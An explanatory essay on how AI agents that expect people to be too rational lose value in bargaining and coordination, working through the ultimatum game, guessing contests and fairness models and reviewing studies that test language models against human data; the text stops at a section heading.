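# What people lose when AI agents expect too much rationality of them in negotiation and coordination

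## What it means to expect too much rationality, and how to count the loss

AI agents now bargain with people, make plans that depend on them and set rules for them to follow. To do this, an agent needs some expectation of how people will behave, and that expectation can be wrong. In a simple bargain that economists call the ultimatum game, an agent proposes how to divide 100 dollars with a person. Each gets the proposed share if the person accepts, and neither gets anything if the person refuses. Suppose the agent offers 1 dollar, expecting the person to accept because 1 dollar is better than nothing. The person refuses, and both end up with nothing.

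*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested how six language models divide sums ranging from $10 to $10,000. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini's stated rationale for why 1 percent was the best offer was that a rational responder "should accept any amount > 0". Across all the set-ups, it offered 7.5 percent on average, while people in the same position usually offer 40 to 50 percent.

The 100 dollars in the example is the surplus, the total gain a deal makes available to the parties. The person or firm the agent acts for is its principal, and the person it negotiates with is the counterpart. For example, Walmart has used chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with its suppliers (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026, *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*). In that case, Walmart is the principal and each supplier is a counterpart.

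A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others actually do. If this particular person would accept 25 dollars or more but refuse anything less, the agent's best response is to offer 25. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. The ultimatum game has more than one. In one equilibrium, the agent offers next to nothing and the person accepts. In another, the agent offers 25 dollars and the person plans to refuse anything less, since neither can do better by changing only their own plan. Game theorists discard the second by assuming that the person cares only about money and would take even a dollar if it were actually offered, so the plan to refuse must be a bluff. That leaves only the lopsided split, which is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The agent worked out that split correctly,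 but it mistook the low offer for a best response to a person who would in fact refuse it.

### Three errors under one word

The word "rational" covers at least three assumptions about people: that they want only money for themselves, that they reason many steps ahead, and that they reliably pick whichever option they judge best. An agent can be wrong about one of these and right about the rest, so saying only that it took the person to be rational is too coarse to be of much use. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) cites a similar division from behavioural economics, into nonstandard preferences, nonstandard beliefs and nonstandard decision making.

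The refused dollar is a mistake about aims. Teo describes the usual way to model such refusals, which is to keep the money in the person's utility and add a term for fairness. Let the offer be x, let the fair share be 50, and let α measure how much the person minds falling short of it. For offers up to 50, accepting is then worth

x − α(50 − x)

and refusing is worth 0, since nobody gets anything and nobody is ahead. If α is 1, a dollar of shortfall hurts as much as a dollar in hand pleases. The offer of 1 dollar is then worth 1 − 49 = −48, so refusing it is the best response, and the lowest offer worth taking is 25. Even someone with an α of 0.03, who hardly cares about fairness at all, does better to refuse the dollar.

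A person with an α of 1 can reason perfectly, choose without error, and still refuse the money. Perhaps they should swallow the insult and take it, but that is a criticism of what they want, and the theory of rational choice does not tell people what to want. The criticism also doesn't help the agent, whose job was to predict what the person would do.

Mistakes about depth of reasoning are easiest to see when everyone clearly wants the same thing. In the guessing contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium everyone picks 0, because each player should guess below whatever average they expect, and so should everyone else. People do not reason that far. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) reran classic versions of the contest with language models in place of one player. In one of the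 original contests, students averaged 36.7, so the winning number was about 24. The models, told that they were playing against undergraduates, averaged between 2.8 (Llama 4 Maverick) and 22.2 (GPT-4o mini).

An agent that guesses 2.8 expects the students to go through many more rounds of outguessing one another than they do (level-k reasoning is the standard way to count these rounds). A guess of 22 is also far below what the students chose, but it is close to the best response. The gap that matters is therefore between what the agent expects people to do and what they do, since the agent's own choice can differ from theirs without being an error.

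People also choose inconsistently. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) had models predict which of two gambles people would take, using 9,831 problems with recorded human choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated at 0.48. Not all of this gap is due to inconsistency, because someone who always takes the safer gamble is consistent but still departs from the rule.

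A similar difficulty arises with newer models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that six general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced only 53 to 70 percent of the spread in human answers, averaged over nine tasks. The models make people too uniform, but a figure for the spread does not separate differences between people from changes in one person's answers from day to day.

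Quantal response is the usual way to build wavering into a model. It is a smoothed best response, in which people choose better options more often but not always. In its common form, a person accepts an offer that is worth u more than refusing with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λu))

where λ measures how sharply the person tells good options from bad. Give the fairness-minded person above, with an α of 1, a λ of 0.1. An offer of 26 dollars leaves this person 2 better off than refusing, and it succeeds only 55 percent of the time. So an agent can understand quite well that people care about fairness, offer a shade more than the lowest acceptable amount, and still lose nearly half its deals.

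### Counting what the error costs

The sensible way to measure the loss from an error is to compare the outcome with what a well-calibrated agent would have achieved. That agent has the same principal and goals, but its expectations match how often people really accept and refuse. This is a modest standard, because the agent's outcome need not be the fairest one and people may still sometimes refuse.

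The calibrated agent offers the wavering, fairness-minded person 37 dollars, because no other whole-dollar offer earns its principal more on average. The table compares this agent with three others. One allows for fairness but not for wavering, one expects pure selfishness, and one splits the money in half. The amounts are average dollars per bargain, calculated with values of α and λ invented for illustration.

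| Offer | Accepted | Principal gets | Counterpart gets | Lost surplus | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 (calibrated) | 92% | 57.8 | 33.9 | – | – |
| 26 | 55% | 40.7 | 14.3 | 36.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.8 | 0.0 | 90.9 | 0 |
| 50 | 99% | 49.7 | 49.7 | −7.6 | 15.7 to the counterpart |

Lost surplus is the total with a calibrated agent minus the actual total. Neither side receives this money. A transfer is what one side gains compared with the calibrated outcome, and the other side's loss is the lost surplus plus the transfer. In the last row, the principal loses 8.1 dollars, which is 15.7 transferred to the counterpart minus 7.6 gained from fewer refusals. In the row for 26 dollars, both sides lose, and the counterpart loses slightly more than the principal (19.6 against 17.1), although the mistake was entirely the agent's.

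Denied deals should be counted separately, in people rather than dollars. Of 100 people offered 26 dollars, 45 leave without a deal, compared with 8 under the calibrated agent, so the error accounts for 37 of the lost deals. Here the count adds little, because every missed bargain destroys the same 100 dollars, and adding it to the lost surplus would count the same bargain twice. The count matters much more when one person's loss is another's gain, as when a family loses a school place to another family. The first family has lost something real even though the total is unchanged.

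Araujo and Uhlig instead use a single number, the share of the proposer's highest feasible payoff that the proposer failed to get, assuming that people accept any offer of 25 percent or more. For models advising one person on an offer to another, this loss is about 92 percent for GPT-5 mini and 31 percent for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek model offered close to half, which people would accept under the assumed threshold, so the missing 31 percent went to the other person. GPT-5 mini's loss comes almost entirely from refusals. Both kinds of loss reduce the principal's payoff, but only refusals reduce the combined payoff of the two people.

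The distinction matters because many models are too generous. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 gave away 68 percent on average in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models and found that four were consistently more generous than people. Only five offered more when the other side could refuse than when it had to accept. A method that counted only harm to counterparts would leave out what principals lose when their models give away too much.

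A single refusal is weak evidence that an agent expected too much rationality. Even the calibrated agent loses 8 deals in 100, because raising its offer to everyone would cost its principal more than those refusals do. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and custom-built Bayesian agents in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents extracted the most surplus, with aggressive proposals that were often rejected.

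### Who can lose

Whether an error destroys surplus or transfers it depends heavily on the structure of the situation. In the laboratory contest in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), the player with the best guess wins £3, and players who tie share it. The experimenter pays out £3 whatever happens, so there is no surplus to lose. Suppose a calibrated agent playing against two people would win half the time, earning an average of £1.50 a round. An agent that guesses far too low and never wins earns nothing, and the two people gain that £1.50 between them.

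In Huang and colleagues' tests, the best model won 17 percent of guessing contests against recorded human play. Whether that is poor depends on the size of the group, since an even share among ten players would be only 10 percent. The win rate also doesn't show whether the models expected too much rationality of people, because a losing guess can be too high or too low.

With only two players, the same error does no harm. Two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower number, so the lower guess wins and 0 can never lose. The models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested averaged between 19 and 26 in this version, whereas first-year students had averaged 36. An agent that guessed low because it expected too much rationality of such a student would usually win.

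An agent in a two-player contest with a fixed total has a safe fallback. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the two payoffs always add up to 4. A player who picks paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, earns 2 a round on average against anybody at all. So an agent that mistakes a weak opponent for a perfect one, and plays this mixture, gives up winnings but breaks even. Against one simple bot with a fixed rule, people finished 24.7 points ahead on average while the models finished 15.6 points behind. Overestimating the bot cannot explain a deficit like that by itself; the models must have been doing something worse than playing the equilibrium. (Against a bot with a different rule they did better than the people.)

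Bargaining is more dangerous because the total can shrink. In the game Fu and colleagues ran, two players have up to three rounds of offers to divide 100 points. Each round of delay multiplies one player's points by 0.6 and the other's by 0.4, and if the last offer is refused, both get nothing. An even split is worth 50 and 50 in the first round, 30 and 20 in the second, and 18 and 8 in the third, a loss of 74 points. An agent that opens low because it expects the other side to give in can therefore leave both worse off, even if they eventually agree.

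An agent that designs a mechanism (a set of rules, such as an auction or a matching scheme, that turns people's choices into outcomes) may have nothing of its own at stake. Suppose a city has an agent design a scheme for allocating 100 nursery places, and parents do well only if they rank the nurseries in a carefully calculated order. Some parents rank them honestly and miss places they could have had. If other families take those places, the loss is a transfer among users, which shows up in a count of denied families but not in a count of filled places. If the places stay empty, surplus is lost as well. The city may pay the same for the nurseries in both cases, leaving parents to bear the whole loss.

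## Testing whether an agent overestimates people

Before a city uses an agent to handle nursery applications, it can test whether the agent misjudges parents by using data on choices people have already made. The tester asks the agent to predict what a group of people did in a particular situation. Separately, the tester puts the agent in that situation, tells it that it faces people from the same group, and records what it does. The tester then compares the agent's prediction with what the people actually chose, and its action with the best response to what they chose.

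A test should compare the agent's prediction with what people actually do, and its action with the best response to that behavior. Researchers often compare the action with the average human action instead, but readers can often calculate the best response from the reported averages.

### Levels of reasoning

The guessing contest makes a good first test, because a player who wants to win has little to go on except what the others are likely to guess. Level-k reasoning sorts players by how many steps they take. Suppose the closest guess to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player ignores the others and picks more or less at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, which is 33. A level-2 player expects a crowd of level-1 players and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. In general, a level-k player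 guesses

50 × (2/3)^k

which gets ever closer to the equilibrium of 0. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) gives examples of how such players talk. One at level 1, who thinks the others will go for 50 to 55, suggests "something like 35". One at level 2 supposes that everybody has already got as far as 40, and wants to "be more clever and play two thirds of 40".

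The students who averaged 36.7 in one of the original contests fall between levels 0 and 1, and the best response to them, about 24.5, falls between levels 1 and 2. So an agent with a perfectly accurate view of these students should come out roughly one level deeper than they do. Only a guess well below 24.5 suggests that it has overestimated them. (The agent's own guess also enters the average, which lowers the target to about 24.0 in a group of 18. The difference is too small to matter here.)

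The average guess can mislead about players' levels of reasoning. If half of a group guesses 50 and the other half guesses 22, the average is 36, though nobody guessed close to that. The contest also needs at least three players to work as a test. With only two, a guess of 0 can never lose, so we can't infer from it what the player expects the opponent to do.

### Five models against described opponents

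Alekseenko and colleagues ran 16 versions of the contest, each copied from an experiment with real people, and collected 50 answers from each of five models in each version. No live people took part. The prompt described the opponents, for example as undergraduates from various faculties, and the researchers compared the models' guesses with the original participants' guesses. They concluded that the models systematically behave in a more sophisticated way than people.

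Four of the versions had 18 players and a published human average, so the target the researchers left out is easy to add. The fraction is one half in the second version and two-thirds in the other three.

| | Undergraduates (2/3) | Undergraduates (1/2) | First-year economics students (2/3) | Conference audience (2/3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human average | 36.7 | 27.1 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Target | 24.5 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
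| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 19.6 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 9.2 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 2.0 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

Of the 20 model averages in the table, 18 are below the human average but only 11 are below the target. In the first column, all five models guess too low, although the two GPT-4o models miss by only a couple of points. In the second column, Llama and Gemini still guess too low, Claude is almost exactly right, and GPT-4o guesses 20.4 when the best guess was 13.5.

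Dividing a guess by the fraction gives the average to which that guess is the best response. For GPT-4o, that average is 33 in the first game and 41 in the second, while the real students averaged 36.7 and 27.1. Taken at face value, GPT-4o slightly overestimated the students' rationality in the first game and badly underestimated it in the second. But its guess hardly changed when the fraction fell from two-thirds to a half, so more likely it had no consistent estimate of their rationality, and its good result in the first column may be partly luck.

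Llama 4 Maverick is the clear case of overestimation. In both games, its guesses make sense only if undergraduates guess about 4 on average. Its explanations also suggest overestimation. Alekseenko and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort them, and it classified 487 of Llama's 800 answers as reasoning all the way to 0, compared with 16 of Claude's.

Yet even Llama's guesses depend heavily on how the prompt describes the opponents. When the opponents changed from mixed undergraduates to first-year students, Llama's guess rose from 2.8 to 15.9 and Gemini's from 14.9 to 23.3. One of GPT-4o mini's answers shows that the fuller description of the first-year students mentioned their lack of training in game theory. The real first-year students had guessed lower than the mixed undergraduates, so the models moved in the wrong direction. Four of the five ended up above the target, though Claude was only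 a point over.

Alekseenko and colleagues also told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. This instruction makes a low guess hard to interpret. If a model follows it by imitating a typical student, it should match the human average, and nearly all the guesses are below that. If the model is trying to win, it should aim for the target, and measured against the target the results are mixed. The instruction may also itself lower guesses. A player who believes that the others think exactly as it does will expect them to match every further step of its reasoning, which eventually leads it to guess 0.

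Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, ran the two-thirds contest without the instruction, telling 28 models only that they were playing against humans. Claude Sonnet 4's guesses averaged 19.9, compared with 16.2 against the undergraduates in the table, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged 21.0, compared with 14.9. This fits the suspicion that the instruction lowers guesses. But Kim also described the opponents differently and gave both models a large reasoning budget, and these changes could also have affected the guesses.

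Rewording the prompt can change whether an agent appears to overestimate people. When Alekseenko and colleagues paraphrased the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average in the first game rose from 22.2, just below the target, to 33.5, well above it. When they turned the contest into a television show in which contestants put stones in a pot, Llama's average fell to exactly 0 in ten of the 16 versions. Someone testing an agent should therefore use several wordings and distrust a conclusion that depends on one of them.

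Model size also matters. Among the other Llama models tested, the one with 70 billion parameters averaged 34.1 in the first game and the one with 405 billion averaged 17.7, with the target between them. A developer who switched from the smaller model to the larger would replace an agent that underestimates students with one that overestimates them.

### Predicting choices between gambles

A model's guess in a contest is only indirect evidence of what it expects of people. Liu and colleagues asked models directly to predict people's choices between gambles. GPT-4o and other models expected people to follow expected value. Among models that reasoned step by step, the correlation between predictions and expected value rose with capability, from 0.57 for the smallest Llama 3 model to 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo.

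A model that gives one answer per problem has to choose one gamble, whereas the human data record what share of people chose each, so even a good forecaster would look too decisive. Liu and colleagues partly address this possible objection by also asking the models what share of people would choose each option. Those predictions followed expected value only slightly less closely. Asking for shares is also the better test, since an agent that makes the same offer to a thousand people needs an estimate of how many will refuse it.

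GPT-4o's predictions correlated more closely with what people chose when it reasoned first (0.61) than when it didn't (0.48). Without reasoning, the models' answers were mostly noise, and GPT-4 Turbo's looked as if it sometimes ignored the stated probabilities. Reasoning gave the models a coherent theory of how people choose, but one that assumed people were more rational than they are. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, it assumed less rationality and came closer to what the humans had done.

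People also assume that others choose nearly rationally. Liu and colleagues borrowed an experiment in which participants saw 47 choices between bundles of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each one showed that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet alone over a bundle of two others suggests that the person likes it a lot, while taking it when there is no alternative shows nothing about their preference. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that treats the chooser as nearly rational, and GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with the participants'. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, GPT-4o's correlation with the participants was 0.87.

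People choose erratically themselves but read other people's choices as if each had a good reason behind it. Asking a panel whether an agent's predictions look realistic may well fail, because the panel is likely to share this error. The test needs to compare the predictions with records of what people did.

### Tests of newer models

Kim's results for OpenAI's reasoning models are much closer to the mark than Llama's. Against humans, GPT-5 averaged 21.3, o3 averaged 21.5 and o1 averaged 20.3. Against other AI models, the same three averaged 0.4, 2.2 and 0. They clearly know the equilibrium and do not expect people to play it. (Kim takes the difference as a sign of self-awareness, but it requires only that a model expects AI opponents to reason further than people.)

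GPT-5's guess is a best response to people who average 32. Expecting that average would slightly overestimate the rationality of the undergraduates who averaged 36.7 and slightly underestimate that of the economics students who averaged 29.3. The description "humans" is too vague for any guess to be correct, so Kim's test can detect a large error but not a small one.

A model might also guess 21 in the contest because it remembers roughly what people do, since economists have published results from it for three decades. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using 121 two-player board games, mostly new variants of noughts and crosses. About 20 people judged the likely outcome of each game without having played it, and the researchers asked language models for the same judgments. For 78 of the games, they could also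 estimate the outcome under optimal play. People's average judgments accounted for 62 percent of the variation in those outcomes, compared with 50 percent for o1's judgments, 71 percent for o3's and 82 percent for GPT-5's.

GPT-5's judgments of games matched optimal play better than o3's did, but matched people's judgments less well. This doesn't yet show that GPT-5 is wrong about people, because a model asked how a game will turn out need not answer as a novice would. Collins and colleagues also instructed the models to judge differently. They could push o3 towards optimal play, but found it harder to get GPT-5 to judge like a novice. For an agent that has to anticipate ordinary people, this difficulty is more worrying than the poorer match.

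In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They begin by pointing out that in some older tests, players at different levels of reasoning can make the same choice. Suppose two players each claim some of ten items and get nothing if their claims overlap. A naive player claims six. The best response is to claim the remaining four, and the best response to that is to claim six again. A tester who sees a claim of six cannot tell whether the player is naive or reasoning two steps ahead.

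In their games, each level of reasoning has its own action. In one game, each player asks for a number of points from 50 to 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two fewer than the opponent or 8 for asking for one fewer. A naive player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on. The researchers described the opponent's level and checked whether each model went exactly one level deeper. DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen did so in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54 percent, usually because it stopped one level short, so if anything it underestimated its opponents.

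The models did much worse when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even when those moves contained little noise, accuracy was 81 to 91 percent in the points game, 10 to 18 percent in an auction in which losers also pay their bids, and below 3 percent in a bargaining game where players make simultaneous demands. The opponents were simulated, so these figures do not measure how well the models predict people. But a model can look well calibrated in one game and be very inaccurate in another, so a firm that wants an agent to bargain should test it on bargaining.

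*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that newer models come closer than older ones to ignoring risk when they choose between a gamble and a sure payment. It suggests that models are getting better at applying a simple expected-value rule and that they bring up other considerations less often. These are the models' own choices, so they lead to errors about people only if the models assume that people choose the same way.

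*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) comes closer to testing whether an agent overestimates people, because its models stood in for people. In one task, the winning strategy is to bet on the more likely outcome every time. Every model chose it, but only 30 percent of people did. But the models differed widely across 16 experiments on human biases. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the effects that people showed, and Gemma 4 31B reproduced 5.

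### Do models just play the textbook solution?

One explanation for the low guesses and the fondness for expected value would be that models have read the solutions. Teo writes a person's choice as

y = s + δ

where s is the choice that standard theory prescribes and δ is a systematic human departure from it. Teo's claim is that a language model produces only s, at least in well-known games whose solutions appear in its training data. People have limited powers of calculation and fall back on shortcuts, which give rise to δ. A model that can retrieve the answer has no need of the shortcuts.

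This fits Llama's guesses and Kim's zeros against AI opponents, but it fits poorly with some of the studies Teo lists in support. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the equilibrium in a single game is for both to defect. A model that produced only s would never cooperate. Yet Teo's table includes Brookins and DeBacker's finding that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people. Teo calls the direction of the evidence consistent because models are "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging" than people, but in this game cooperating more means moving away from the equilibrium. The evidence is also mixed in the ultimatum game, where some models offer almost nothing and others give away more than half.

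Teo lets s stand for a level-k or quantal response prediction wherever the equilibrium is an implausible description of behaviour. That makes the claim harder to refute and less useful for testing an agent, since a great many choices fit at least one standard model.

Other studies find models that fall short of people. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025), Lu places models between levels 0 and 1 in the guessing contest, below human subjects. *Rationality Check!* (2025) scored older models on several games, and only one, Google's text-bison, beat the human score (0.78 against 0.72). The guessing-contest results may be out of date, but *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar shortfall in games with two equilibria, where players need to settle on the same one and knowing the textbook solutions is little help. People settled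 on the same one in 47 to 53 percent of pairings, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS did so in 44 to 56 percent. The other models, which have a more conventional design, did so in only 17 to 33 percent, although two players tossing coins would succeed half the time.

The evidence from rock-paper-scissors is mixed. Zheng and colleagues used a version in which the equilibrium is to play paper half the time. The models instead chose the three moves about equally often, which is the equilibrium of the ordinary game. They may have retrieved a familiar solution that no longer applied, much as Teo would predict. But the people in the experiment also chose the moves about equally often, so this result does not distinguish the models from people.

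Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots with exploitable habits. A player using the equilibrium strategy would choose at random and win about a third of the rounds whatever the bot did. The strongest models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, spotted the bots' patterns and won more often than the 411 people who had faced the same bots. Given a long enough record of an opponent's moves, these models didn't play the equilibrium strategy or assume that a predictable opponent was perfect.

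In a later paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that models do not adjust in this way. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and describes them as players with a fixed level of reasoning, which mostly gets deeper as the model gets larger. The largest model was an exception, guessing 44.44 in the two-thirds contest almost every time, well above the human average.

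The main evidence for fixed play comes from a public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to each player. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. People start by contributing about half their tokens, then cut back by an average of 0.91 tokens a round. The models' average contributions stayed level or rose at every model size, and the largest model did not reduce its contributions even in a round known to be the last.

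People in this game cut back partly because they see others doing so. The Qwen models played in groups with one another, so if no model in a group started to free-ride, the others lacked that reason to contribute less. Their steady contributions are therefore weak evidence that they cannot revise their expectations. In a separate test, the largest model raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token that the others gave on average, close to the usual human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The models' failure to react to the last round is harder to explain this way. But these are small models from an older family, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that stronger ones do adapt.

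Teo's account is probably best treated as a warning about particular models in particular games. Some models do tend to expect textbook rationality from people, and this tends to increase with capability and step-by-step reasoning. But the tendency varies too much for anyone to predict, without a test, which way a given agent will err.

### When the belief is right and the action is wrong

Calculations that work back from a model's guess to the average it expected assume that the model acts on its expectations, but sometimes it doesn't. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models as they repeatedly played two-action games against an opponent with fixed tendencies. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to recover the opponent's tendencies from the model's internal activity just before it chose. In about 95 percent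 of games, the best response to the recovered tendencies would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34 percent of the way from random choice to the best possible play.

What a probe recovers isn't necessarily a belief, because the model may never use that information. But Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked the models what they expected the opponent to do. The stated expectations were usually less accurate than the decoded ones, and the models did not make full use of either.

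Part of the reason may be that these models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar's models could reason first, and when the researchers described the opponent's level in words, the models' actions matched their expectations at almost every depth. The exceptions came when the models had to judge the opponent from its past moves. Against an opponent that did not think strategically, they identified its play correctly but then went several levels deeper than the best response. Anyone who saw only their actions would conclude that they had overestimated the opponent. Against the deepest opponents, they again identified the play almost exactly, but in 64 of 80 trials they made the naive choice of 70.

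To find such a gap, a tester needs to record the agent's forecast and its action separately. In the first contest, the students averaged 36.7. If an agent forecasts an average of 36, its best guess is 24. If it guesses 15 instead, it has predicted the students well but failed to act on its prediction. An agent that forecasts 22 and guesses 15 is acting sensibly on a wrong forecast. If an agent forecasts 22 but guesses 24, its two mistakes cancel out, and it would pass a test that measured only its guesses. It might then fail badly in the next game, where the mistakes add up.

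It is safer to collect the agent's forecast and its action in separate sessions, because an agent that has just stated a forecast may follow it only because it is in the conversation, and one that has just acted may produce a forecast to match. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) uses a related method for the trust game, in which one player sends money, the amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return. The model takes the role of a particular person, forecasts how much it will send over several rounds to a partner with a known strategy, and then plays, so its forecasts and choices can differ.

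The tester can also give the agent the real human data. If the agent then chooses the best response, its forecast was the problem. If it still chooses badly, better information about people will not be enough. Sobotka and colleagues tried something similar by writing the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices a great deal but did not reliably improve their payoffs.

If an agent will negotiate over many rounds, testing only its first forecast is not enough. Sobotka and colleagues compared how the models changed their beliefs with the changes that the evidence justified. The two matched well in the early rounds, but by round 10 of the two-action games, the measure of how well they matched had fallen to less than half its starting value. By then, the models were reacting too weakly to what the opponent did. An agent could start with a fair estimate of the other person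 and still miss signs that they are about to leave the negotiation.

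## Pricing a low offer that a person refuses

The ultimatum game is the easiest place to measure the loss from overestimating a person's rationality, because it has no second round in which an agent could notice that the other person is losing patience.

The split in a subgame-perfect equilibrium depends on the smallest amount the proposer can offer. If there is no smallest amount, as Fehr and Schmidt (1999) explain in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, the only such equilibrium is for the proposer to offer nothing and the responder to accept. The proposer could lower any positive offer slightly and still have it accepted, so no positive offer can be a best response. If the responder sometimes rejected an offer of nothing, the proposer would do better to add a fraction of a cent and be sure of a deal. When the smallest unit is a dollar, there is a second equilibrium, in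 which the proposer offers 1 dollar and the responder accepts it but would reject an offer of nothing.

### What people offer and refuse

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported the first experiment on the game in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Their subjects divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split and the average offer was 37 percent. A week later, when the subjects had some experience, only 2 of 21 offered half and the average fell to 32 percent. This was a small move towards the equilibrium, and it lost the proposers nearly a quarter of their deals, as responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

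Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4 percent and the average refusal rate was 16.2 percent. That refusal rate covers offers of every size, so it doesn't tell an agent what will happen to a particular one. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, give the rough shape. People almost always accept 40 to 50 percent. Acceptance falls as offers shrink, and below 20 percent it quickly approaches zero. Given how often people refuse, proposers earn most by offering either about 40 percent or an equal split. (Chimpanzees come closer to the textbook prediction than people do.)

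Acceptance rates near zero need some explanation other than careless mistakes. People may often make mistakes that cost as little as refusing 5 dollars out of 100, but under quantal response, those who care only about money still accept any positive offer more than half the time, however careless they are. Güth and Kocher also reject the idea that people are merely confused, and they describe a human version of the error discussed here. Some participants work backwards to the equilibrium, propose it, and usually end up with no deal.

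An agent can't assume the same refusal rates everywhere. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' data, people refused less often when the sum to be divided was larger, and the median sum was only 10 dollars. Responders' behavior also differed by region, although proposers' did not. People were less willing to accept when they had to name their lowest acceptable offer in advance, so a firm that bases its forecast on a questionnaire asking for that figure may expect too many refusals.

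In the usual experiment, the players also divide money that neither has earned. Güth and Kocher report that when experimenters auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for their role as responders did for theirs. Equal splits nearly vanished, and offers settled around a third of the money. A supplier who thinks the buyer has earned a larger share may accept terms that a student in a laboratory would reject.

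### When nothing is better than a little

The penalty for falling short of a fair share, introduced earlier, is a simple case of Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion. In the full model, a person's utility is their own money, minus α for each dollar by which the other player is ahead, minus β for each dollar by which they themselves are ahead. If a responder accepts x out of 100, with x under 50, the proposer is ahead by 100 − 2x. Accepting is therefore worth

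x − α(100 − 2x)

and refusing is worth 0, so the responder accepts when

x ≥ 100α / (1 + 2α)

which is 25 when α is 0.5. (The earlier calculations measured α against the shortfall from an equal share. Someone who is 1 dollar short of half is 2 dollars behind the other player, so an α of 0.5 here describes the same person as an α of 1 there.)

We can reach the same threshold by comparing what each player loses when an offer is refused. A person who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so takes at least (1 + α)/α dollars from the other player, which is 3 dollars when α is 0.5. Refusing 25 costs the responder 25 and the proposer 75, exactly 3 to 1. Refusing 10 costs the responder 10 and the proposer 90, so punishing the proposer is cheaper when the offer is lower.

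As α grows, the threshold approaches 50 but never reaches it. Even an α of 4, at which a person will give up a dollar to take only 1.25 from the proposer, produces a threshold of 44. So nobody in this model refuses an equal split, and because Fehr and Schmidt keep β below 1, nobody refuses more than half either. A few real people do refuse more than half, which the model can't explain.

The model also shows how an agent could misjudge people even if it learned from accurate data. Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain why people who insist on fairness in a two-person bargain accept very lopsided outcomes in a competitive market. They argue that a single responder can punish an unfair proposer, but one trader among many usually can't, because somebody else will take the deal. A fair-minded trader then behaves just like a selfish one. An agent that had learned about people from market prices might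 conclude that they care only about money. It would predict the market well, but it would then offer a supplier a 10 percent share in a two-person bargain, which the supplier might refuse.

### The price of a refusal

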